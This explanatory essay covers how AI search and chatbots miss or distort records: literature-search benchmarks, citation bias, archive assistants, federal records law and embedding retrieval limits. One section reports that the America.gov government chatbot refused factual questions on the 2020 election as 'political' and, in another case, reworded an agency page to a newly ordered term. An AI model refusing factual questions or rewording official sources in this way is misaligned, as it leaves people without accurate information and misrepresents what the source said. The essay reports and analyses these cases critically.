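| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 21% | 29% |
| Gemini (Google) | 15% | 19% |
| Grok (xAI) | 13% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 4% | 8% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3% | 4% |

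On average, o3 found 11 of the 53 papers and Doubao found fewer than two. In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent found the experts' own survey, so it could have consulted a list of the papers it missed.

The scores are low partly because the lists were short. The precision figure implies that o3 named roughly 40 papers per topic, so its recall would have been only about 70% even if the experts had chosen every paper it named. Its actual recall was far lower.

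The model is also old by now. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave three current agents a neutral description of each topic, and the best recall was 25%. This is a surprisingly small improvement, given how much models have improved at other tasks. The newer agents gained mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

### Are human reference lists a fair standard?

An agent would score zero on this test if it named 40 excellent papers but none of the experts' 53. The result is therefore only as good as the experts' lists, and Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) argue in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* that such lists are a poor standard.

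In one study, a language model judged how relevant the citations in 250 computer science papers from June 2025 were to the papers that cited them. It rated 51% of the human authors' citations as moderately relevant or better, compared with 86% and 88% of the papers in lists of the same length from the two best AI rankers.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The judge saw only the title and abstract of each cited paper, not the reason it was cited. Computer scientists often cite Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, because they used it, and its abstract will seem irrelevant to a paper on, say, translation. Sahu and colleagues accept that such citations are legitimate, though they think there are too many. The AI rankers also chose papers by comparing the same texts the judge compared, so their high ratings are unsurprising. Nobody has yet checked the judge's ratings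 against those of human readers.

The criticism applies less to TaxoBench, which draws on surveys. A survey is meant to map a field, and its diagram of the literature is unlikely to include software that was merely used to prepare it. The scores would be low even if the criticism were entirely right. If only 51% of the experts' papers were relevant, and every one the agents found was among them, recall would be about 41% for o3 and 49% for the best of the newer agents, which would still miss half of the relevant papers on the experts' lists.

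The precision figures are distorted more, because some of the papers counted as mistakes were probably good ones that the experts had never seen or had no room for.

### What multi-step search adds

Sahu and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence in favour of AI search. They built a system in which a language model reads a whole paper and writes a variety of keyword searches, which the system sends to arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The system follows the references in the papers it finds, and the references in those, then ranks everything it has collected. Researchers have long followed references this way, but few have the patience to do it for thousands of papers.

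Keyword search alone found at most about 15% of the papers the human authors had cited, even in its first 100,000 results. The multi-step system found over 80% in its first 10,000.

Most people will look at far fewer results than that. The best version of the multi-step system had 10% of the cited papers in its top 20, 22% in its top 100 and 52% in its top 1,000. The keyword search did far worse, with 0.3% in its top 100, but its results were unranked, which makes it a weak comparison. The multi-step system also had a finished paper to work from, while a researcher who is just starting out has only a question. ScholarQA, the Ai2 tool behind Asta's literature summaries, worked from only the paper's abstract and had 13.5% of the cited papers in its top 100.

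So the gain is largest for people who can screen thousands of titles, as teams writing systematic reviews in medicine often do. An unknown researcher in a small department might also benefit, because an AI ranker has no personal ties in the field. About 5% of the human authors' citations were to their own work or a co-author's, against about 2% for the best AI rankers.

Searches by trained librarians are a harder benchmark for AI tools than a simple keyword search. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) compared four widely available AI tools with a set of papers that librarians had found through Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Given an ordinary question, the tools often returned fewer papers than requested, and few of them matched the librarians' set. Structured searches, with terms joined by AND and OR, returned more records that Kudelka could trace,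 but the results still changed from run to run. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, reports similarly that Elicit, an AI research assistant, returned less irrelevant material than completed evidence reviews but missed more of the relevant studies.

Librarians' searches are slow, however, and many researchers have no librarian to ask. A paper covered in Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) suggests that AI could save a lot of time, with people still supervising. Using an AI tool to add papers to the results of a conventional search seems a good way to get much of the benefit. Some researchers already work like this. One of the drug-development specialists interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) never relies on a single AI tool, for fear of missing relevant studies,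 but another has largely replaced manual searching with AI.

### Which papers the tools favour

When an answer has room for only a few dozen of thousands of papers, small preferences in the ranking have large effects. These effects are unusually easy to study in Asta because Ai2 publishes counts of what Asta cites. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa know of no other dataset of this kind. By late October 2025, Asta had cited about 2.1 million publications, 55% of them from 2020 or later.

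arXiv was the most common source, followed by *PLoS ONE* and *Scientific Reports*, two very large open-access journals. All of the top ten appear to be free to read. The ninth is listed as the "Italian National Conference on Sensors", with 11,716 publications, which is almost certainly a mislabelled open-access journal called *Sensors*.

This fits what one would expect from a tool that can search the full text only of open papers, but it doesn't show how strong the preference is. These sources publish so many papers that they would rank high in almost any count, and a large share of all scientific papers were published in the past few years. A fair test would compare each source's share of Asta's citations with its share of the relevant literature. Some of the preference for new and well-known work does come from the index, which Semantic Scholar's developers say emphasises direct title matches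 and highly cited papers with recent dates.

Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa also asked Asta ten questions about their own field, the study of science, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's influence. The first round of reports cited 262 references from 105 sources. *Scientometrics*, the field's main journal, supplied the most, with 41, followed by *PLoS ONE* and arXiv. About a fifth of the references had more than 100 citations each, but 28 had none, so Asta does not cite only famous papers.

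There is less evidence about authors. The Asta study has no breakdown by author, but it argues that the tool favours researchers in fields that post a lot of work on arXiv. That would put historians, who publish many of their main findings in books, at a disadvantage compared with computer scientists.

Which papers a system finds also depends partly on chance. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked the same ten questions again four days later. For one question, 21 of the 22 original references reappeared, but for another, only 13 of 38 did. A reader could not tell from the second report that the other 25 were missing.

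### The bias of ignorance

Lahlou and colleagues use the phrase "bias of ignorance" for the case in which a relevant paper never enters the set being considered. They distinguish it from a type II error, which here would mean looking at a relevant paper and wrongly rejecting it. A careful review team keeps a list of the papers it rejected, so a colleague can question a bad decision, but that list won't include papers the team never saw.

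People who search by hand also miss papers, but a systematic review normally lists the databases, search terms and date of the search, so another researcher can repeat it and perhaps see why a paper is missing. The user of an AI tool typically knows only the prompt, and the same prompt may return different papers at a later date.

The choice of papers can change what a review concludes. Lahlou and colleagues assembled 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable and had two researchers and Claude each rate them. The researchers agreed on the 31 most relevant papers, but only six of these were in Claude's top 31. Two random picks of 31 would share about three papers, so the agreement was not much better than chance.

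The researchers then had Claude write one review from each set, using the same prompt. The review based on Claude's own selection was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral. The researchers' selection included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, and the review based on it was critical and addressed power, although nobody had asked for either slant.

The comparison involved one team working on one topic, and the human selection was not neutral either. The two researchers' initial ratings agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Other experts might well have chosen a third set of papers and produced a third review. All 280 papers were already in the pool, so the comparison shows the effect of ranking but not the additional effect of papers that never reached the pool.

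Lahlou and colleagues report that their own search missed at least one important paper. They could tell because they knew the field, but someone who asks for a review to learn about a field usually can't tell what is missing.

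## What happens when a government answers for its own records by chatbot?

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot at America.gov to answer public questions about federal services and information. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for other agencies, runs the site. According to Schrader (2026), in *Trump’s A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies’ words*, the National Design Studio, a White House unit, built it, and the commercial models Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from xAI, write the answers.

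Thomson Reuters and Ai2 run systems that answer questions about other people's records. When a government runs a chatbot for its own records, it also writes those records and decides which ones to keep and publish. This should make mistakes easier to correct, because the government needs nobody else's permission. It also gives one party control over every stage at which an embarrassing record could go missing.

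### The first two days

President Trump presented the site at an event in Washington, and reporters immediately tried it on subjects where Trump disputes the official record.

- **29 September, at launch.** Reporters who asked about the 2020 election learned that Joe Biden had won it with 306 electoral votes, and that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result.
- **29 September, while Trump was still speaking.** The Associated Press asked about the election again, and the chatbot declined to answer "political questions". The agency's story, which ran as ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), reports the same refusal on Trump's impeachments and felony convictions.
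- **30 September, about 9:15 a.m.** Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, describes refusals on the election, the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace. A colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won.
- **30 September.** Agence France-Presse repeated a question about election fraud that the chatbot had answered the day before, and got a refusal. But when it asked about Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, the chatbot still said no and cited the official price index (The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026)).
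- **30 September, late afternoon.** Lotz was again getting the original answers on all three subjects.

The refusals began on the chatbot's first day, affected only some users, and had at least partly stopped by the end of the second. The usual short account, that the chatbot answered truthfully on the first day and stopped answering on the second, is therefore oversimplified.

Nobody outside the government has established what caused the refusals. The Associated Press story also ran in Fortune as *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), under a longer headline that blamed the White House, but the article doesn't show who or what was responsible. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated" to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". It responded on launch day, after a CNN fact-checker asked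 for comment, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026).

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel agency, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A factual question about an election may be close to what a model considers too political, so chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may also treat the same question differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or the president's party wants.

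Both accounts fit the evidence. The 30 September refusals quoted by Lotz and Agence France-Presse both include the words "I do not provide political commentary", which suggests that somebody had written a rule against such commentary, though perhaps long before the launch. A new rule and stored copies of older answers would produce the same mix of responses, but a second change would then be needed to explain why the original answers returned. The GSA could settle the question by publishing the instructions with their dates. It did not immediately reply when Lotz asked about the guardrails, and the chatbot does not disclose them when asked.

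### A week later

Schrader, who writes for the art news site Urgent Matter, put about 40 questions to the chatbot on 6 October and saved every answer. Many of the answers were good. The chatbot rejected three false premises Schrader planted and gave an accurate history of the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts, the federal arts funder.

The chatbot also changed the agencies' wording. On the day of the launch, Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Endowment's page on grant priorities still had the old term, but the chatbot's summary of that page had the new one. When Schrader asked for an exact quotation, the chatbot gave the original text and cited the order as the reason for the new term in its own wording.

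This is a small matter, and the summary was otherwise right, but an applicant who searched the Endowment's page for the phrase in the summary would not find it. Schrader could trace the change to its cause only because the executive order is public.

Another answer is harder to judge. The chatbot described a July executive order on the Smithsonian Institution, the national museum group, mainly as a directive about signs on sidewalks. It left out the order's finding that the Smithsonian's leaders "cannot be trusted to tell America's story with honesty and gratitude". Every summary leaves something out, and a model could have dropped that passage without being told to. Still, the omission is odd because the passage explains why the order exists.

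### Chatbots that show more of their working

The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, released its own chatbot on 7 October. According to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026), a model from OpenAI translates the user's question into SQL, a database query language, and the software runs that query on the agency's personnel records. Each successful answer comes with a menu that shows the exact query. A user who asks how many people the government hired last year can see, for example, whether the query counted from January or from October, when the budget year starts.

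The agency also names its source, a single family of personnel datasets. Bernhard Kluger, a former official, found that the chatbot could not give the number of probationary employees who lost their jobs in 2025. The administration dismissed large numbers of these employees, who are new or recently promoted. Showing the query lets users check an answer, but it does not help when the data lacks the figures they need.

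The agency plans to connect this chatbot to America.gov. Showing the queries would be well worth continuing, but it works only for questions that a database can answer with a count or a table. A reader couldn't check a summary of an executive order this way, because it has no query behind it.

Britain started earlier and moved more slowly. Its Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat, a RAG system that searches the government's main website, and tried it on a limited group of users in 2023. In results published in January 2024, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but accuracy fell short of what the service thought a government site needed, so it held off a general release. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, and a government's name can make people less likely to check the answers of any official chatbot.

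Before a larger trial with business users in late 2024, the British government announced that the system would have guardrails against questions that might force it to take a political position. Refusing such questions is a normal precaution for a civil service, and America.gov's designers may have intended nothing more. The difficulty is deciding which questions count as political. Who won the 2020 presidential election is a matter of official record, and the US National Archives publishes the electoral vote count on its website.

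### What agencies kept, scanned and left online

Even a chatbot with perfect instructions could answer only from records that survive. In the United States, a records schedule determines in advance which ones are kept. *The Two Machines*, an essay by MetaArchivist in a newsletter about archives, cites the National Archives' estimate that only 1–3% of federal records are permanent. Agencies or federal storage centres destroy the rest when the schedule allows, so they never reach the archive.

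The percentage makes the loss sound worse than it is, since much of what agencies destroy is routine paperwork that few people would ever want. MetaArchivist's stronger point is that archivists and agency staff judge a whole series of records at once, often decades before a researcher thinks of the question it would have answered. People still make these judgments, but software increasingly carries them out. The National Archives publishes its general schedules as a data file that office software can import and use to delete records when their retention periods end. A chatbot asked about a destroyed series will find nothing, and unless its corpus includes the schedule, it cannot distinguish a file that an agency lawfully destroyed from one that never existed.

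Most surviving records are on paper, so a search system can't reach them until somebody scans them. Agencies then decide what to leave online. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, agencies took down or altered thousands of web pages and datasets on subjects such as climate change, reproductive health and gender. The Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions* says an exact count is impossible, but cites a report by Christopher Marcum that roughly 3,000 to 4,000 datasets were removed from public access. Sometimes agencies left the data in place but removed the tool for exploring it.

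Data.gov, the government's catalogue of public data, lists at least 500,000 federal datasets, so the removals come to less than 1% of the total. But the agencies did not remove datasets at random, so someone who asks about the subjects they targeted is much more likely to find data missing than someone who asks about rainfall or bridge inspections.

Many of the removals did not last. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* reports that most of the data taken down to comply with the president's first-day orders came back. Some of it came back diminished:

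- The Social Vulnerability Index, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), returned by court order, but the CDC no longer updates it.
- The Household Pulse Survey's historical data again include answers on gender identity, but the survey has stopped asking the question.
- The CDC still collects the data for a survey of new mothers known as PRAMS, but no longer publishes them at the federal level.

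A chatbot would probably have the most trouble with the first of these. The index is official and a search will find it online, but only its date shows that it is getting old.

The Data Rescue Project is the best-known attempt to save such material. Ithaka S+R's *Preserving At-Risk Public Data* describes it as a collaboration between three organisations of data librarians and other data specialists. Its volunteers download datasets, write descriptions of them and store both outside the government. The project had 1,233 records by the end of August 2025, according to Information Today, and more than 3,000 by late April 2026, according to beSpacific's *The race to save US government datasets before they’re deleted*. The Guardian's *Things were going dark left and right* (2026) reports that more than 20 groups now do this kind of work.

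The 3,000 rescued items do not show that nearly all of the 3,000 to 4,000 removed datasets are safe, because volunteers also save data that they think are at risk but that agencies never removed, and nobody knows what happened to some of the datasets that did disappear. Rescued copies also stop being updated. The University at Buffalo Libraries' *Government Information Data Rescue* guide lists an archive of the CDC's public datasets as they stood on 28 January 2025, which will go out of date just as Ross's copy of American case law will.

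These copies may not help users of America.gov. The site's notice says answers will come from "official government sources", and a copy held by volunteers is not an official source, even if it matches the lost original exactly.

### Assistants in the archives

Archives have begun to offer chatbots for historical records too. The European Parliament's archive has Archibot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. Luxembourg's national library has a chat tool for its digitised newspapers and other printed works, and suggests that users ask it to summarise what happened on 1 January 1944. Both tools retrieve documents, write a short answer and cite the documents they used.

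The US National Archives is further behind. In a demonstration to staff, a pilot called Archie AI described itself as an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some archivists. The agency's *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*, updated in February 2026, lists an AI search of its online catalogue as a pilot in progress and a public chat interface only as a plan with no date.

Finn and Khosrowi argue in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'* that these tools blur finding sources with interpreting them. Archibot's page tells users to type a search and then to enter a question. It suggests questions such as what the Maastricht Treaty was, which someone could answer without visiting an archive. The archive announced in its publicity that its records "now speak directly to citizens".

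A historian with a question searches widely for documents, chooses among them for stated reasons, asks who wrote each one and why, and compares the result with other people's research. Finn and Khosrowi object that an archive assistant goes straight from a handful of documents to an account of the past, and that the reader cannot see which of these steps it skipped. A summary of committee minutes can easily present what the committee wanted on paper as what happened.

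Archibot bases each answer on at most ten documents. It selects them from 75,000 quality-checked files, about 5% of the 1.5 million the archive has available. One admirer nevertheless wrote on LinkedIn that history was finally available in a way that is "not intermediated, is not filtered, not opinionated".

Finn and Khosrowi see considerable benefits in the tools. A researcher can ask in ordinary language and find documents that share a theme but no keyword or catalogue tag. Members of the public can explore archives that once required a visit and some training. Some answers include a warning about possible bias in the documents, or a statement that they are based only on those documents. Finn and Khosrowi mostly want archives to describe the tools more plainly. An archive could state how many documents a tool searches and how many it uses, and label the output a "document synthesis" instead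 of an answer.

They also consider the objection that people misread archives long before chatbots existed. They reply that the tools make this mistake easier to make, and are more opaque and error-prone than the experts they might replace. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It is mainly interface text, publicity and social media comments, and none of it tests what users of an archive assistant come away believing. Most people would otherwise have used an encyclopedia or gone without an answer, rather than asking an archivist. The doubts about language models' ability also date from early 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. But a better model would not remove the limit of ten documents or make Archibot search the 95% of the files it leaves out.

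### What 800 catalogue entries contain

An archivist can explain why a set of papers exists and what it is useful for, but software gets only what is in the catalogue. In *The API as Archivist*, MetaArchivist tested how much context the US National Archives' catalogue provides by retrieving 800 records across eight subjects through its API, the interface that other programs use to request entries. The audit checked each record for twelve kinds of context, such as a title, an identifier, a creator and a place in the archive's hierarchy.

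Ten of the twelve were present in every record, but only 22.9% of the records had a description, meaning any text that explains what a record is and how it came about.

| Subject | Records with a description |
|---|---|
| Revolutionary War pensions | 85% |
| Revolutionary War widows' pensions | 70% |
| Internment of Japanese Americans | 18% |
| Film and sound recordings | 8% |
| Records created digitally | 2% |
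| Nazi Party membership files | 0% |
| Federal datasets | 0% |
| Federal email | 0% |

Family historians have used the pension files for generations, and archivists have focused on the records people use. An AI system searching the catalogue will therefore find plenty about a widow's pension in 1820 but very little about a government email.

All 800 records had dates, but each date was for the larger series or collection rather than the item, so a pension application from a known year may carry only the range 1800–1900. The Nazi Party files scored almost 11 out of 12 despite having no explanatory text. Software using the catalogue entries could report that these files are among State Department records, but not how they got there or what care a reader should take with lists that a persecuting regime drew up.

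This is the work of one author, who devised the scoring system and calls it a heuristic. The overall figure of 22.9% is not an estimate for the whole catalogue, because it depends on the choice of subjects, which seem to have had equal weight. But the contrast between subjects is too large for either problem to explain. As MetaArchivist says, the interface is not at fault, because it returns what archivists wrote. The National Archives is now piloting AI that writes the missing descriptions, so a future assistant may rely on context that another model supplied.

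### Are the chatbot's answers records too?

Suppose someone gets an answer from America.gov on 30 September that she qualifies for a benefit, and an agency later says she never did. She would want the government to have kept the answer, but it is unclear whether it is required to.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026, addresses when AI material counts as a federal record. Under the act, information is a federal record if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and keeps it, or should keep it, as evidence of what the government did or for its content. Using AI does not by itself create a record; that depends partly on what the agency does with the material, such as relying on it for a decision or circulating it.

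Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that under the guidance, staff need not keep search results they never used or notes they made for their own convenience. All the common uses in the guidance are by staff, and it doesn't discuss chatbots that serve the public, so applying it to America.gov takes some guesswork.

The chatbot's standing instructions are probably records, because they resemble two kinds of record listed in the guidance: code related to AI use written by or for an agency, and saved prompts that serve an official purpose. Gemini and Grok themselves are probably not records, because commercial software counts only if the agency has significantly modified it.

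The hardest question is whether the chatbot's answers are records. They are likely to be if an agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business, and telling citizens about federal services looks like official business. But an agency does not necessarily receive material that stays on a vendor's platform, so an agency that saves nothing could argue that it has no record to keep. The act, however, requires agencies to make adequate records of their essential transactions, and it would be strange if that duty did not cover giving official information to the public.

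An agency can destroy even a record as soon as it is no longer useful, if the agency needs it for less than 180 days and no legal or financial obligation depends on it. Each agency is mainly responsible for classifying its own AI material. There is a reasonable argument for discarding most answers, since a complete archive would also record what millions of people asked about their health, debts and immigration status. That argument does not apply to the chatbot's instructions, which contain nobody's private questions.

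Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request documents from federal agencies. The GSA is an agency, so a request for the instructions could go there. The National Design Studio may be out of reach, because courts have held that the act does not cover White House units that only advise and assist the president. FedScoop's *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden* (2026) reports that the Court has agreed to hear a dispute over the records of DOGE, the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led. The ruling may affect how far the act reaches into the White House.

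British law is simpler on this point, because it covers any information a public authority holds, whether or not it counts as a record. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used that law to obtain the questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT for his official work.

Requests for American government records may take a long time to answer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall calls the Freedom of Information Act broken. He notes that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. The next version of America.gov, which will let people complete forms and applications such as enrolling in Medicare, is due in early 2027. At the Department of Education's pace, a request for the first version's instructions,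 filed on the day it launched, might still be unanswered when the next version replaces it.

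## How does a relevant record drop out of an answer unnoticed?

A record has to pass through several steps to appear in an AI answer. Whichever step drops it, the reader sees only an answer that doesn't mention it.

In a fictional example, a state appeals court held in 1974 that a landlord who accepts rent after giving a tenant notice to leave has withdrawn the notice. No later court has overturned or limited the decision. A tenant in that state got notice in March and paid April's rent, and the landlord cashed the cheque. She asks an AI system whether she still has to leave. The 1974 decision would probably win her case if the system's answer includes it.

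### Six ways to lose a court decision

The system's operator may never have collected the record. Every corpus has gaps because publishers refuse licences, update feeds lapse and courts charge by the page.

Even if the operator has a copy, software may have trouble reading it. A decision from 1974 began on paper, so a program that recognises letters in page images has to turn it into text. Such programs sometimes split words, and a keyword search for "acceptance" misses "acc ept ance". Language models tolerate some of this damage. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces at random inside the words of contracts, code and maths problems, then asked models to compare two versions of each document and list the missing lines. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst when the damage was moderate, as is typical of scanned text, and partly recovered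 when a space followed every letter. Tong and colleagues suggest that these models can work with whole words or single letters but have trouble with a mixture. The test involved comparing documents rather than searching, and real scanning errors also swap letters, so the results don't show how many old decisions a search misses.

The software then splits the decision into passages, and the passage about accepting rent may not name the state or the court. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often this sends a search to the wrong document. They tested a standard system on 362 non-disclosure agreements, which tend to differ only in names and dates, and more than 95% of the passages it retrieved came from the wrong agreement. To reduce these errors, they had a language model write a summary of about 150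 characters for each document, which the software attached to every passage from that document before indexing. This greatly reduced the errors, though many remained for non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies. Generic summaries worked better than ones that two legal experts had helped to design.

The other losses happen after the tenant asks her question. The first search ranks the passages and keeps perhaps the top 100, so it drops a decision ranked 130th. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question alongside each remaining passage and shortens the list again. A reranker could easily treat the 1974 passage as being about rent payments and rank passages about eviction above it. Finally, the model that writes the answer may read the passage and leave it out, as Claude did with 11 of the 31 papers that Lahlou and colleagues gave it.

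### An illustrative calculation

The rates in this table are invented. Each is the share of relevant decisions that survive a step, among those that reached it.

| Step | Survival rate | Left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus has a legible copy | 0.9 | 90 |
| The first search finds it | 0.7 | 63 |
| The reranker keeps it | 0.8 | 50 |
| The answer mentions it | 0.8 | 40 |

The chance that the decision reaches the tenant is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 40%, even though no single step looks terrible. Making the first search perfect would raise the chance only to 58%. If the right answer depended on three decisions, each with an independent 40% chance, the tenant would get all three about 7% of the time.

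Real rates depend heavily on the question. For broad questions, 0.7 may be too high, since the best agent in the TaxoBench test found only a quarter of the experts' papers. Rates also vary between records, which an average doesn't show. A recent, much-discussed decision may pass every step nearly every time, while an old one in unusual language is more likely to be missed at several steps.

### Documents that searches rarely reach

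Information scientists have a measure for this kind of inequality. Azzopardi and Vinay, in *Retrievability* (2008), argued that a search system shapes its users' view of a collection, and that evaluators should therefore look at which documents it lets people reach. They took the idea from transport planners, who study how easily people can get to different places, as they explain in a companion paper, *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*. The retrievability of a document d is

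r(d) = Σ_q o_q · f(k_dq, c)

The sum runs over a large set of queries q. The weight o_q reflects how likely or important a query is, k_dq is the document's rank in the results for that query, and c is the cut-off. The function f equals 1 if the rank is within the cut-off and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the cut-off is 10 and only three queries matter. People make the first 50 times a month, and the 1974 decision ranks 4th. They make the second 30 times, and it ranks 12th. They make the third 5 times, and it ranks 9th. Its retrievability is 50 + 0 + 5 = 55. With a cut-off of 20, it would be 85.

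The cut-off matters more in an AI system than in an ordinary search engine. A search engine user can go on to the second page of results, but a language model that receives six passages has no access to those ranked below them, and the reader of its answer doesn't know that any were left out.

To compare whole collections, researchers calculate a Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if every document is equally retrievable and approaches 1 if a few documents take nearly all the places in the results. For N documents in ascending order of retrievability, it is

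G = Σ_i (2i − N − 1) · r(d_i) / (N · Σ_i r(d_i))

Four documents with scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3 have a Gini coefficient of 0.1. If the scores are instead 0, 1, 2 and 7, the coefficient is 0.55, and no query in the set retrieves the document that scored 0.

A high coefficient does not prove that a system is bad, because some documents, such as duplicates and blank forms, should be hard to find. The result also depends on the queries, which researchers often generate automatically from words in the collection. But the test has the big practical advantage that nobody has to decide which documents are relevant to which question. It also shows which items are hard to find, which usage statistics can't do. *Measuring the retrievability of digital library content* (Jahani et al., 2024) points out that digital libraries mostly study their users or their logs. A log can show that nobody opened an item,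 but not whether people didn't want it or couldn't find it.

Patent searchers look for earlier inventions that would make a new patent invalid, and missing one document can be enough to get the answer wrong. Bache and Azzopardi warn in *Improving Access to Large Patent Corpora* that even a careful searcher may miss important patents because of the retrieval system.

### Why embeddings cannot represent every combination

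Embeddings make some documents hard to retrieve together. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a text at a point in space, with one dimension for each number. A space with only one dimension is like a street with shops A, B and C in that order. Someone who asks for the two nearest shops can get A and B, or B and C, but never A and C. Extra dimensions allow a search to return more combinations, but the total number of combinations also grows very quickly with the number of documents.

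Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, turned this into a formula. Suppose there are n documents and a system should be able to return any set of k of them, with every wanted document scoring at least 2γ higher than every unwanted one. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each set of documents needs its own query, which is a point at distance 1 from the centre of the space.
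2. For any two different sets, there are two documents that the queries must rank in opposite orders by a clear margin. This forces the queries to be at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In d dimensions, a ball's volume grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the larger ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones.

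The number of possible sets, C(n, k), therefore cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)^d. If γ is 0.1 and there are a million documents, a system needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return every possible pair, at least 425 for every set of 100, and at least 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Most web-scale search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

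These are minimums, and more dimensions are needed in practice. Weller and colleagues also let a computer adjust the points freely, with no language involved, until every pair was retrievable. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, although the formula gives a minimum of 4.

They then wrote a plain-language test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like, and 1,000 questions with two correct answers each. The answers cover nearly every possible pair of 46 people. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reproduces one of the questions, "Who likes Joshua Trees?" One of the right documents describes Geneva Durben, who also likes quokkas, river otters and soy sauce. The task is simple, but leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100. When the collection contained only the 46 relevant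 people, the best model still put fewer than 60% of the right documents in its top two.

### Does the limit matter in practice?

The formula applies to a system that must be able to return every combination of documents, but users never ask for most combinations. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) checked whether the limit affects realistic questions in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They took 20 datasets, including LIMIT, and used the known answers to calculate the best possible query point for each question. On nearly every dataset, these ideal points retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The main exception was a Covid-19 collection where a typical question has 529 right answers, which is consistent with the formula because it predicts trouble for large sets.

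The software that actually converts questions into points did far worse, with recall rarely above 50% and often below 25%. Training on similar questions barely helped. One model learned LIMIT's practice questions perfectly but then scored 7% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues also proved that, for one artificial task, a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to beat chance, even though a small network could do the task perfectly.

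Weller and colleagues are right about the limit, but most systems fail well before they reach it. There is usually a point in the index whose nearest documents are the right ones, but the system doesn't find it.

Other designs do much better on LIMIT, and each has a cost:

- **Keyword search.** BM25, a standard method from the 1990s, came close to a perfect score. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score on the small version fell by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models.
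- **Several embeddings per document.** Multi-vector systems store one list of numbers for each word or part of a word. On the small version, *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) reports 91% for its own model and 84% for an older one, against 19–54% for models with a single embedding. The index grows with the length of the text, as *NeoMME* (2026) notes, and comparisons take more computing.
- **Reading everything.** Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once, and it answered every question correctly. This works for 46 short texts, but having a model read ten million court opinions for each question would be absurdly expensive.

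The last result also shows why rerankers are useful, since a model that reads the text itself doesn't depend on embeddings. But a reranker scores only the records that the first search passes on, so it cannot recover a decision that the search ranked 130th and left out.

The tenant's question is easier than the queries in LIMIT because only one decision matters, but harder because she asks about "cashing a cheque" and the court in 1974 wrote about "waiver". Combining keyword and embedding search would give her the best chance of finding the decision.

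### How searching shapes the conclusion

Missing records do more damage when they all support the same side of an argument. A research agent chooses each search based on what it has already read, so an early document that supports a claim can lead it to more documents that do. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this skews what an agent reads relative to the evidence available to it.

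For each question, they fixed a pool of documents and gave each document a score from −1 to +1. In the medical part of the study, a score near +1 means that a trial very probably reported a significant increase in some outcome, and a score near −1 means that it very probably reported a significant decrease. The target is the average score over the whole pool. The Opened Mean is the average over only the documents the agent opened, and the selection error is the gap between the two averages.

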